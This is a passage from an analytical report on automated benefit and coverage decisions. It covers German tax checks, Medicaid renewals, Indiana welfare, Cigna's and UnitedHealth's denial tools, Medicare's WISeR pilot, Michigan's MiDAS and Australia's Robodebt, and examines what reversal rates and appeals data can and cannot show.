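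None of these percentages shows whether the assessments were correct. The random checks should provide that evidence, but Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz's *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung* (2020) reports that auditors found faults in officials' work on 293 of 488 randomly selected assessments (60%) in the state of Rhineland-Palatinate. The officials had asked for more information in only one case in five, and they had checked the randomly selected returns no more thoroughly than returns where they only had to clear a few flagged points.

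The 60% includes cases in which an official only failed to clarify the facts, so it is not the share of people who paid the wrong tax. The errors the auditors could quantify came to more than €184,000 in tax set too low and almost €9,000 in tax set too high. About 95% of that money was in taxpayers' favor, which fits the idea that lenient processing mostly costs the state.

The state randomly selects about 2% of its more than 1.3 million income tax assessments a year, so officials should check roughly 26,000. That sample is large enough to estimate even a low error rate precisely. But if officials notice only half of the errors, their estimate will be half the true rate, however many cases they check. The results also inform decisions about the program's rules nationwide, so poor checks in one state can affect taxpayers in others.

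The auditors asked for specific instructions, including that officials request the necessary documents and not accept a claim just because it seems plausible. The tax authority replied that officials had handled most of the audited cases before it began new training. Bavaria's auditors made a similar criticism and recommended dropping part of the system until the ministry had shown it was worth the cost. By June 2025 they considered their concerns largely addressed, according to the Bayerischer Oberster Rechnungshof's *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuer* (2025). The improvements to random checks that they list are training courses and a conference session, which are less convincing than a new audit of the checks would be.

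### Automatic Medicaid renewals in the United States

Medicaid, the US health coverage program for people with low incomes, requires members to renew regularly. States must first try to renew coverage using data they already have, such as wage records. If the data show that a person still qualifies, the state renews the coverage without asking them for anything, which officials call an *ex parte* renewal. Otherwise, the state sends a form, and a person who doesn't return it can lose coverage.

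Automated Medicaid renewal differs in an important way from approve-only automation because coverage can end for "procedural" reasons without anyone judging that the member is ineligible. When the computer can't renew coverage, the member has to act, whereas an officer has to decide any Canadian visa application that the computer can't approve.

This became a major problem in 2023, when a pandemic rule that had kept people enrolled ended and states resumed renewals. TechTarget reported that, as of October, 55% of people who kept their coverage had been renewed automatically. About 70% of those who lost coverage lost it because of incomplete paperwork. Some had probably ignored the form because they were no longer eligible, so the figure doesn't show how many people lost coverage wrongly.

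Many states' systems tested whether they could renew a whole household instead of each person in it. This hurt children, who could qualify for coverage at higher incomes than their parents. *Ensuring Compliance with Requirements to Conduct Medicaid and CHIP Renewal Requirements* (2023), a letter from CMS, the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, reports that the income limit for adults was at or below 133% of the federal poverty level in most states. The median limit for children, including a related program called CHIP, was 255%.

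In a typical state, a parent whose household income is 200% of the poverty level no longer qualifies for coverage, but their child does, and the state's own data prove it. A system that tests each person separately renews the child immediately, while one that tests the household as a whole can't renew everyone, so it sends a form covering both. If the parent doesn't return the form, perhaps knowing that they no longer qualify, the child loses coverage too.

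The systems applied a fixed rule as programmed, but the rule was wrong. NAMD, the association of state Medicaid directors, responded that the question of households versus individuals had not come up before. CMS wrote to every state on August 30, 2023. By September 21, 29 states and Washington, D.C., had acknowledged the problem, according to HFMA's *CMS pressures states to restore Medicaid coverage for some beneficiaries*.

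Those states had to stop removing people in this situation and restore coverage to the roughly 500,000 people already affected. CBS News reported that CMS could not say how many were children but called it "a significant number". Maryland suspended all procedural terminations in August and reinstated 5,153 children, according to Maryland Matters' *Federal officials warn of inappropriate Medicaid terminations* (2023). The state backdated their coverage so that those who had lost it in May, June or July had no gap.

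The reversal was fast and reached people who had never complained, which individual appeals could not have done. States could find those affected because they had records of who lived in each household and why coverage had ended. Backdating can pay for care a family received during the gap, but it can't replace a doctor's visit the family put off. According to CBPP's *Unwinding Watch*, CMS later required states to report by the end of 2024 whether they were following the renewal rules, including the duty to attempt an automatic renewal for every member.

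Automation has since become normal for renewals but not for new applications. In the Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *2025 Medicaid and CHIP Eligibility, Enrollment, and Renewal Policies Survey* (2025), 29 states reported that their systems handled more than half of ex parte renewals without a caseworker. Nearly half of states either could not decide new applications automatically within 24 hours or did so for fewer than 10% of them. The gap makes sense because states have much more information about existing members.

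New applicants are also waiting longer. In the median state, 21.9% of people whose applications were decided in the first quarter of 2026 had waited more than 30 days, up from 17.8% a year earlier, according to Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *H.R. 1 Readiness Tracker Update* (2026). In North Dakota the figure was 69.3%. Efficient renewals haven't prevented these backlogs, but the delays have many possible causes, so the figures don't show that automatic renewals made new applicants wait longer. A 2025 law also put a 10-year delay on enforcing many federal rules meant to simplify enrollment, according to KFF's *Medicaid and CHIP Eligibility, Enrollment, and Renewal Policies*, and states are preparing to check whether members meet new work requirements.

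People who lose a benefit at renewal may need it as much as those who keep it. *Program Recertification Costs* (Homonoff and Somerville, 2021) found that people who lost food assistance because their renewal interview came later in the process were as needy as the average participant. Most soon returned, but a quarter stayed off the program for more than a year.

### Indiana's welfare modernization

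Agency statistics rarely show what would have happened without automation. Indiana provides an unusually good comparison because, in the late 2000s, the state introduced a new system in some counties before others and left out about a third of them. In the counties with the system, IBM processed applications remotely, replacing much of the help people had received from local caseworkers.

This program automated processing more than judgment. It changed how people applied, submitted documents and reached someone who could help, but it did not hand eligibility decisions to a learned model. Its results are therefore evidence about removing caseworkers from the process, but they provide little evidence of how accurately a machine can decide a case.

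Wu and Meyer (2023), in *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, used linked records on nearly three million recipients to estimate the effects. One year after the change, enrollment had fallen by:

- 24% in TANF, which provides cash assistance
- 15% in SNAP, which provides food assistance
- 4% in Medicaid.

Wu and Meyer attribute most of the difference between programs to how burdensome renewal was in each. The declines were larger in poorer counties and in counties that got the system earlier.

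It matters who left, because a fall in enrollment could be good if those people didn't qualify. The system pushed out needier people who were already receiving benefits, but among new applicants it deterred the less needy. An official who looked only at the average income of everyone enrolled could have missed both effects, because losing poorer recipients raises that average and turning away better-off applicants lowers it.

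Indiana's system and automatic (ex parte) Medicaid renewal are both forms of automation, but ex parte renewal requires the state to gather the evidence, while Indiana's system left more of that work to claimants and gave them less help with it. The people who most needed the benefits were apparently the least able to do this work.

Indiana eventually ended the IBM system, but much of the drop in Medicaid enrollment remained. Unlike the states that restored coverage in 2023, Indiana could not reverse one faulty rule and reinstate everyone affected. Some people had missed a deadline or given up on a call, and others had never applied, so the state had no list of people it owed coverage.

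## Appeals data on automated health coverage denials

Health insurers record every denial, so unlike Indiana, they can list the people affected by their decisions. But a wrong denial usually stands unless the patient or doctor contests it, so appeals provide much of the public evidence on whether automated denials are right.

Insurers can deny coverage after treatment, by refusing to pay the bill, or before it, under **prior authorization**, which requires the insurer's approval in advance. ProPublica reports that many US states formally require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it for medical reasons.

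### How software makes a doctor's sign-off nominal

Regulators told ProPublica that they expect the doctor to examine the patient's records, check the coverage policy and use professional judgment. Software can replace most of that work by selecting the claims to reject and putting them in a queue, so that the doctor only has to approve the batch.

The best-known example is PxDx, a system at the insurer Cigna. It largely uses fixed rules to check whether the procedure on a claim matches the patient's diagnosis. Company documents that ProPublica obtained show that Cigna's doctors used it to deny over 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said, "We literally click and submit," and estimated that 50 denials took 10 seconds, according to Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*.

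Doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on each denial can sign off on 300,000 in about 100 hours. Spending ten minutes on each would take 50,000 hours, or roughly two months of full-time work for 150 doctors. The sign-off was therefore a formality, whether or not the denials were correct.

Cigna says it uses the technology to verify coding on standard, low-cost procedures and to pay doctors faster. If the rules only catch billing errors, a doctor's review may add little. But then the rules are making the decision, and Cigna should have to show that they are accurate instead of relying on the doctor's signature.

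Two Cigna members, Suzanne Kisting-Leung and Ayesha Smiley, sued in federal court in California. They allege that Cigna broke state rules requiring a "thorough, fair, and objective" review, according to The Hospitalist. Cigna called the lawsuit "highly questionable". The 1.2-second figure comes from the company's own documents.

Time targets can weaken review even when doctors open the file. A later ProPublica investigation, reproduced by the physicians' group PNHP, describes Cigna dashboards from early 2022 that listed four minutes for a prior authorization and four and a half for a hospital discharge decision. Day, a former Cigna reviewer, recalled medical directors saying they couldn't do the cases in four minutes, "Not if you want to do a good job". Four minutes may be enough for a simple request but is probably too short for a long hospital record.

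### nH Predict and the end of nursing-home coverage

Reviewers may also have enough time but too little authority, which is the concern about nH Predict. This machine-learning system uses past patients' records to predict how long someone will need care after leaving the hospital. It belongs to naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020. UnitedHealth is the largest provider of Medicare Advantage, the private plans that many Americans choose instead of traditional Medicare, the government's insurance for older and disabled people.

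According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the news site STAT reported that UnitedHealth managers set clinical staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the algorithm's projection, which is less than five hours for a projected stay of 20 days. Staff could barely depart from the projection if the goal applied to each patient, but if it applied to the average, they could extend one stay by shortening another.

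The families of two deceased members sued in November 2023. Their central allegation, as summarized by the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota in its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), is that UnitedHealth and naviHealth used nH Predict to deny care in violation of the members' insurance agreements. The original complaint alleged that the tool had a 90% error rate, based on how often denials were reversed on appeal, and that only about 0.2% of members appeal.

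UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum replies that nH Predict is a guide that helps families and care providers plan, and that the company bases coverage decisions on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* quotes a spokesperson saying the lawsuit "has no merit". The dispute is hard to settle from official policy alone, because managers can discourage staff from departing from a tool that is officially optional.

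UnitedHealth's internal documents could help, and in March 2026 a magistrate judge granted or partly granted the plaintiffs' requests in six of seven categories, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The court later gave UnitedHealth until April 29 to produce the records, some of them nearly nine years old, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29*. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota moved the deadline for the plaintiffs' experts on class certification to September 14 in its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026). Certification would let the families sue on behalf of other members too.

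The *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) shows that in August the two sides were disputing whether UnitedHealth had waited too long to raise a defense against the claim that members overpaid for their insurance. The court had not yet decided whether nH Predict caused wrongful denials.

In October 2024, the majority staff of the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay had risen from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. The increase followed the purchase of naviHealth, but the timing doesn't prove that naviHealth's algorithm caused it.

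### What a reversal rate can show

Suppose an insurer issues 10,000 denials. Patients appeal 20 of them, and the insurer reverses 18. The reversal rate is 90%, but it doesn't show how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong. Even if the insurer decided all 20 appeals correctly, the total number of wrong denials could be anywhere from 18 to 9,998.

The 20 appeals are not a random sample. People may be more likely to appeal when they have a strong case or a doctor willing to do the paperwork, which would make the reversal rate higher than the true error rate. But people with strong cases may be too sick to appeal, so the unappealed denials could include many serious mistakes.

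Newer federal data have the same problem on a larger scale. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), a report by the health department's inspector general, examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities. It covered 19 companies with about 86% of Medicare Advantage members, for June 2024. They denied 12% of requests, patients or providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the companies overturned 95% of those, according to PALTmed (2026), a medical society for long-term care. For every 10,000 requests, that works out roughly as follows:

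| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Approved at first | 8,800 |
| Denied, never appealed | 984 |
| Denied, overturned on appeal | 205 |
| Denied, upheld on appeal | 11 |

The companies therefore reversed about 17% of all their denials. If every unappealed denial was also wrong, the share of wrong denials would be 99%. The inspector general concluded that the companies had initially denied some patients necessary care, and that the result "raises concerns about denials that were not appealed" (quoted in AMA's *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage*).

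NaviHealth handled half of these admission requests. According to the American Hospital Association (AHA), it denied 14%, compared with 11% when insurers handled requests themselves and 9% for other contractors, and insurers overturned 97% of its denials on appeal. These figures raise concerns about naviHealth but are weak evidence about nH Predict, because they cover admissions, whereas the lawsuit largely concerns when coverage ends. NaviHealth's patients may also have differed from the others.

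A reversal also doesn't always mean the first reviewer misjudged the file. In a separate Medicare program for home health care, reviewers overturned 51.6% of appealed denials in 2024, up from 35.4% a year earlier. Home Health Line reports that the most common reason was that the provider had sent additional documents. In those cases, the original denial may have been reasonable given the evidence available at the time, although the patient still had to wait.

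A low reversal rate is also hard to interpret. Medicare Advantage insurers overturned 36% of appealed denials for long-term care hospitals, according to HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*. The insurers' initial decisions may have been more accurate than those for nursing facilities, or the insurers may have been less willing to change them. Insurers decide the first appeal themselves, so the reversal rate partly measures how willing they are to correct their own mistakes.

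Reviewing a random sample of all denials avoids the selection problem. The inspector general did this for a 2022 report and found that 13% of denied prior authorization requests met Medicare's coverage rules. Its 2018 report had found that insurers overturned 75% of appealed denials, a figure that the Office of Rep. DelBene (2026) cites in a letter about AI review. The two reports cover different years and cases, but they show how misleading it could be to treat a reversal rate as an error rate. Because insurers deny millions of requests, even 13% represents many patients.

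### Medicare's WISeR model

Traditional Medicare had rarely used prior authorization before January 2026, when the federal agency CMS introduced it for 13 services in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The program, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), is due to run through 2031. It covers services that CMS considers prone to fraud or overuse, including steroid injections for back pain, skin substitutes for wounds and some knee surgery. Axios' *Medicare's prior authorization has doctors on edge* (2025) also lists deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease.

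CMS assigned one technology company to each state. A doctor can request approval in advance, or treat the patient first and have the company review the claim before Medicare pays. Medicare's usual claims contractor must follow the company's decision. GAO, Congress's audit office, concluded in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) that the program "effectively transfers decision-making authority" to these companies and that CMS should have submitted it to Congress before it took effect.

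In CMS's WISeR model, software can approve a request alone, but a licensed clinician must review every refusal. Canada's approve-only visa systems are similar. Under the *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, when a company refuses a request that doesn't meet the coverage rules, it earns a share of the money Medicare saves. That share can be as high as 20%, according to a legal complaint quoted by Courthouse News. Canada doesn't pay its visa officers for refusals.

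At that rate, a company could earn up to $200, before other adjustments, for refusing a $1,000 procedure and would earn nothing for approving it. Low scores for accuracy and speed reduce the payment by only 5% to 10%, according to records that the digital-rights group EFF obtained by suing CMS. The worst-scoring company would still receive about $180.

CMS has other safeguards. A company loses its payment if the doctor gets the refusal reversed by resubmitting the request or winning an appeal. The company also pays to review each resubmission, so wrongly refusing a doctor who persists is unprofitable. CMS audits decisions and can withhold payments or end a company's participation. The quality of those audits is very important because a wrong refusal that nobody contests remains profitable unless an audit finds it.

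### Approvals, delays and lost care in WISeR's first year

In Texas, Cohere Health approves about 62% of requests on first submission and 84% after physician review, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*. More than half of the requests not approved at first are therefore approved later. This suggests that the review is more than a formality, although new documents may explain some of the change.

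In *CMS WISeR Model* (2026), by Innovaccer and the Ohio State Medical Association, Innovaccer says it approves about 80% of cases in Ohio. It also says it dismisses about 22%, for example because the program doesn't cover the service, so the two figures must be percentages of different totals. In Washington, Virtix Health denied more requests than it approved in the first three months, according to EFF.

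The delays are better documented. Companies are supposed to answer within 72 hours, but EFF's records include a request that went unanswered for 83 days. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes warning letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies. In New Jersey, 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter on February 6. Later that month, CMS learned that the Arizona company, Zyter, had sent no decision letters.

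Zyter said its problems were technical and did not affect the clinical review. The New Jersey company took "full responsibility" and said it had resolved most causes of the backlog. Both companies described start-up problems, so some delays may prove temporary. An April survey of 16 Washington hospitals found that approval alone took four to eight weeks for procedures that had once been completed in about two weeks.

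Some doctors suspect that AI has invented or garbled information. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes an Oklahoma radiologist who documented four times that a patient had no numbness, yet the refusal cited numbness. The head of Humata Health, which handles Oklahoma's requests, said he hadn't heard of any AI hallucinations. The required human review failed to catch the error, but the case doesn't show that AI caused it, since a hurried person could make the same mistake.

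The first study of WISeR's effects compared the six states with the rest of the country, using health records from the two years before launch and the first six months after it. Use of steroid injections for back pain fell 15% and use of other targeted services fell about 20%, relative to trends elsewhere, according to the University of Minnesota's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use*. Use of services that CMS had planned to include but left out did not change significantly, which makes it more likely that WISeR caused the drop.

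The reduction in injections shrank from about 21% in the first quarter to 9% in the second, perhaps because clinics learned the new process. The researchers could not tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Appeals data can't show this either, because a patient who gives up before making a request has no denial to appeal.

CMS had not released comprehensive data on the program by June, according to the letter from DelBene's office, and the reported results don't include a reversal rate for appeals. Medicare official Abe Sutton acknowledged that the agency had planned for a possible change in the volume of appeals and the resulting cost. The program's future is uncertain. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a resolution to repeal it, but a House committee had approved a spending bill that would cut off its funding. The temporary law that keeps the program running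 expires on December 11, 2026.

### Why appeals are a weak remedy for urgent care

People have to appeal a denial when they are least able to handle the work involved. In the nursing-facility data, 82% of denials went unappealed, even though appeals almost always succeeded. Some patients may have accepted a different kind of care or learned that they didn't qualify. Others may have been too ill to appeal or not known that they could.

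Even a successful appeal can come too late. Initial denials delayed admission to rehabilitation facilities and long-term care hospitals by five to six days on average, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care*. Many patients also owed a daily charge while they waited in the hospital. If nursing home coverage ends, a family may have to choose between paying the bill and taking the patient home, which could mean missing weeks of rehabilitation.

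WISeR adds an obstacle because doctors can formally appeal only denied claims. A doctor whose request is refused in advance must therefore perform the procedure and bill for it before appealing, at the risk of not getting paid. The doctor can instead resubmit the request as often as necessary and ask to speak with a clinician at the company. This is quicker in principle, but works poorly if the company hasn't sent a letter explaining the refusal. One New Jersey doctor told Tahir that by the time approval for a back procedure arrived, the patient had gone to the hospital for more expensive care.

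A successful appeal also doesn't help other patients refused under the same rule. If an insurer overturns nearly every appealed denial of a certain kind, it could reopen the rest without waiting for complaints, much as states did when they restored Medicaid coverage in 2023.

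## Inquiries and lawsuits over automated benefit decisions

Michigan and Australia eventually reopened automated decisions that most of the people affected had never appealed, and insurers could do the same with their denials. Both governments acted only after lawsuits, press coverage and official reviews, which also uncovered internal documents about who knew of the errors and when.

Both governments used fixed-rule systems that automatically issued fraud accusations or debt bills, the opposite of approve-only automation. Australia later found another fault, this time in the system that cancels jobseekers' payments.

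### How MiDAS made a fraud finding

Unemployment in Michigan peaked at 15.3% after the 2008 financial crisis, and by 2010 the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that auditors also found the agency might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments. In October 2013 the agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which processed claims and searched them for fraud.

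A 2020 opinion in a lawsuit over the system, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, calls MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". The software followed decision trees that the agency had written:

1. MiDAS compared what employers reported with what claimants had reported, and flagged mismatches.
2. It sent the claimant a questionnaire. People who had chosen electronic contact had 10 days to answer, and people who used paper mail had 14.
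3. If the claimant didn't answer in time, MiDAS recorded that they had intentionally misled the agency. Certain multiple-choice answers had the same result, even if the claimant said the mistake was not deliberate.
4. It sent notices demanding the money back plus a penalty of two to four times the overpayment. The claimant had 30 days to appeal.
5. If there was no appeal, MiDAS sent a bill with interest. The state could then take the person's tax refunds and part of their wages.

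Fraud requires intent, but MiDAS had no way to assess it. In practice, the system treated a failure to reply as an admission of fraud, although people had many innocent reasons for not answering. Some questionnaires concerned benefits from years earlier and went to an old address or to an online account the person no longer checked. CSG, a consulting firm, had advised the agency to make clear that a reply was not voluntary, but the form didn't warn that failing to reply would lead to a fraud finding.

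Patti Jo Cahoo, the lead plaintiff, collected benefits in the first half of 2013. Her former employer said she had quit, which would have made her ineligible, and in May 2014 the system posted a questionnaire to her account. She said she never saw it, though she admitted deleting some of the agency's emails because she was no longer claiming benefits. A year later the agency billed her for $7,095 in benefits and a $28,380 penalty.

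CSG had also recommended that the software only propose decisions for an examiner to review. Examiners would have needed a manager's approval to disagree with the software but not to agree with it, so even this rejected safeguard would have made agreeing easier. The firm also advised the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they considered it too harsh on claimants, though that reluctance may have been one of the claimants' better protections.

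The system also worked from poor data. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports that MiDAS accused people based on incomplete information because of a faulty import of old records. Some employers' wage figures covered a whole quarter, and the agency spread them evenly over the weeks. Someone who worked for the first six weeks of a quarter and then claimed benefits could appear to have worked throughout.

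### Who noticed the false accusations

Steve Gray, who directed a legal project for unemployed people, noticed a sharp rise in fraud cases around the time MiDAS started. Kruth (2015), in *New unemployment system flags more fraud, but advocates say many are innocent*, reports that the agency recorded over 26,000 cases in 2014, more than five times the yearly average.

Claimants had to disprove accusations of fraud. George Patterson, a millwright, had recorded every payment in a ledger, but the agency told him he had committed fraud and owed $18,000. He hired a lawyer with $2,000 he had set aside for taxes, and a judge found no evidence against him. His successful appeal corrected that decision but did not change the program that produced it, and in June 2015 he received another fraud finding for the same period.

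David Vela, an electrician, could not appeal in time because the agency sent his notice to the wrong address. He learned of the accusation when the agency began taking a quarter of his pay each week, which it continued to do until a judge cleared him.

The agency's managers had several warnings. The backlog of appeals peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015. A state audit found that judges had upheld only 8% of the agency's misrepresentation findings and had reversed, dismissed, changed or sent back the rest, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). If the agency had been able to count these rulings each month, it would have had a usable warning.

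Stephen Geskey, an agency lawyer, testified that he had advised against using the decision trees for fraud and that the advice "went unheeded". The court's 2021 opinion, *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (FindLaw), does not establish which director received his advice. Sharon Moffet-Massey, who became director in April 2014, got updates on MiDAS every week or two but said she knew of no "issues" with it.

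In August 2015 Moffet-Massey had the automatic fraud decisions switched off, after staff told her the system was finding fraud too often. The system had been making these decisions for 22 months. The next month the US Department of Labor told her that an automated system may not make fraud determinations, and she replied that her agency could find no such limit in the rules. The department formally found a violation in November.

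MiDAS also brought in money. According to Kohl's *Automated Stategraft*, the state's fund for penalties and interest grew from $3 million to more than $69 million about a year after launch. A rise in false accusations could therefore look like a success in the budget, though the fund's growth doesn't prove that officials kept the system for the revenue.

### Why the MiDAS error rates differ

The best-known figure, that MiDAS was wrong 93% of the time, comes from a review that Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported in December 2016. According to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017), the state had reviewed 22,427 of 53,633 flagged cases and found no fraud in 20,965. The 93% covers only this first batch, but Carr and Kohl both apply it to the whole program.

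Later reviews covered other cases. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (May 2017) gave interim results for cases with some staff involvement. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (August 2017) gave results for every fraud finding that nobody had appealed.

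| Date of results | Cases covered | Share of fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 22,427 decided by computer | 93% |
| May 2017 | 14,454 with some staff involvement | 47.5% |
| August 2017 | 40,195 decided by computer, not appealed | 85% |
| August 2017 | 22,589 flagged by computer and referred to an investigator, not appealed | 44% |

The rows overlap, so they can't be added. If the 2016 batch is part of the 40,195, the agency reversed about 74% of the other computer decisions. Overall, it reversed 43,928 of the 62,784 unappealed cases, or about 70%, according to the Small Business Association of Michigan's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*.

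A reversal did not always mean that the person owed nothing. In August the state said that most of these people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. In the May results, 72% of reversals happened because the agency had averaged wages over a quarter, a practice the Department of Labor had disallowed. The agency dropped those cases unless the employer supplied weekly figures, so it may have cleared some people who had been overpaid. The reversal figures measure how often the state could not support an accusation of fraud, which is the right test for a penalty of up to 400%.

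The reversal rate for accusations was much lower when staff were involved, though still 44%, compared with 85% when they weren't. The whole difference can't be attributed to human judgment, because the agency didn't choose at random which cases to refer to staff, and staff could apply the same decision trees as the computer.

It is also not always clear which cases had a human decision-maker. An agency witness said that an examiner had made the findings against another plaintiff, Kristen Mendyk. But the log, the court's only evidence on this point besides the agency's account, marked the changes as "batch", meaning automatic, and showed that they were made seconds apart, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

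MiDAS also offers an unusual check on what appeals can show, because Michigan reviewed the findings that nobody had appealed. Appeals resolved only 4,955 cases, about 7% of the total. Judges declined to uphold 92% of the misrepresentation findings that reached them, and the agency later reversed 70% of the unappealed ones. The two figures are based on different tests, but the early appeals gave a roughly correct warning. The audit that reported the appeal results came out 18 months before the state finished its review.

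### Refunds, court rulings and the Michigan settlement

By 2019 Michigan had refunded more than $20.8 million to nearly 40,000 people and was still looking for about 500 who had not claimed their money, according to the state's *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (2019). It had also dropped criminal charges against 186 people, WKAR (2017) reported. More than a thousand of the people accused of fraud had filed for bankruptcy, according to Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* (2020).

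The first federal lawsuit ended in a settlement that made several reforms binding. *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) describes them. Trained staff had to review every potential fraud case, and the agency had to obtain wage records that could be matched to particular weeks, send findings by mail as well as email, and wait until any appeal was over before collecting money. Michigan later banned fraud findings based only on computer-identified mismatches and cut the maximum penalty from 400% to 100%.

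Compensation for other losses took much longer, and the courts disagreed about who could be liable. In *Cahoo*, the trial judge denied two agency supervisors immunity, but a federal appeals court reversed that decision in 2023 (*Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.*, FindLaw). US officials are generally immune from such claims unless they violate a "clearly established" right. The four remaining plaintiffs had received notices and a chance to appeal before the state took any money, and no earlier case had established that this was inadequate. The appeal process therefore helped protect the supervisors, even though few people had used it. The court did not decide whether the questionnaires and notices were constitutional.

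Claimants did better in a state case, *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022). Michigan's unemployment agency had demanded $19,910 from Grant Bauserman, who protested online and on time. The agency took his tax refund anyway, and withdrew its accusation almost ten months after making it. The Michigan Supreme Court held, four to three, that people can sue the state for damages when it violates their rights under the Michigan constitution and they have no other adequate remedy. Two of the three dissenters argued that only the legislature can create such a right to sue. The third would have kept an older test that sometimes lets courts allow damages, but would not have allowed them in this case.

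The state settled for $20 million, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). Every eligible claimant was due to receive more than the state had taken from them, and 969 were to get hardship awards averaging $4,131 for harm such as bankruptcy or eviction.

But only 3,206 people filed claims, about 8% of the 40,000 whom the agency had first estimated to be affected. According to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024), an earlier ruling on filing deadlines had limited the case to people from whom the state first took money on or after March 9, 2015, which excluded those who had lost money in the system's first 17 months. Fewer than half of the 8,205 people who qualified filed a claim. Kohl reports that the agency was still collecting from some people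 who had missed the 30-day deadline, including people whose findings had been sent to the wrong address.

### Income averaging in Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services began its own automated debt program, which the public came to call Robodebt, in about July 2015. The program looked for benefit overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year by comparing the income that recipients had reported every fortnight with tax office figures, which covered longer periods. To compare them, the system divided the tax office's figure evenly among the fortnights, a method called **income averaging**.

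Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then loses the job and receives benefits for the second half. They correctly report no income while on benefits. The tax office records A$26,000 for the year, and averaging spreads it over all 26 fortnights:

| | Actual income per fortnight | Averaged income per fortnight | Benefits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 13 fortnights | A$2,000 | A$1,000 | No |
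| Last 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$1,000 | Yes |

The person now appears to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits. If they received A$500 a fortnight in benefits, and an income of A$1,000 a fortnight would have disqualified them, the system calculates a debt of A$6,500, although they owe nothing. Averaging also understates their income in the first half of the year, but this doesn't cancel the error because they were not receiving benefits then.

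Averaging gives the right answer for someone whose pay never changes. People who need benefits for part of a year are unlikely to have steady pay, since they have often just lost a job or work irregular hours. The method was therefore least reliable for many of the people the government used it on.

The department told the recipient to explain the discrepancy, though it could reasonably have used the averaged figure as a reason to ask an employer for payslips. If the recipient failed to explain it, the system's figure became a debt, according to the Federal Court of Australia judgment approving the latest settlement, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). The government then took the money from later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts.

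This reversed the usual burden of proof, under which whoever claims a debt must prove it exists. Someone contacted in 2016 about the 2010–11 year might have needed payslips more than five years old from an employer that had since closed. Some government lawyers also assumed that an averaged debt showed the person had failed to report a change in income, which could justify a penalty. The Royal Commission's overview called this "an extraordinary assumption".

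The government unlawfully claimed debts of at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, according to the Federal Court. It recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them, an average of nearly A$2,000 each.

### The warnings before and during Robodebt

The first known warning came in November 2014. The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, received legal advice that the proposed averaging "did not accord with legislation", according to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*. The program went ahead the following year.

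Once the scheme was running, several bodies could have stopped or corrected it. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which heard appeals against benefit decisions, repeatedly rejected averaging as proof of a debt, but the government kept using it for everyone else. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that several inquiries by oversight agencies didn't end the scheme either. According to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), the Royal Commission criticized two oversight bodies, the offices of the Commonwealth Ombudsman and the information commissioner.

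Public criticism was heavy by the end of 2016, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). The government kept raising debts solely from averaged income until November 2019, when it announced that it would stop. A class action began the same month. By then Robodebt had operated for more than four years, including almost three years after its faults were public. MiDAS's automatic fraud findings had lasted less than half as long.

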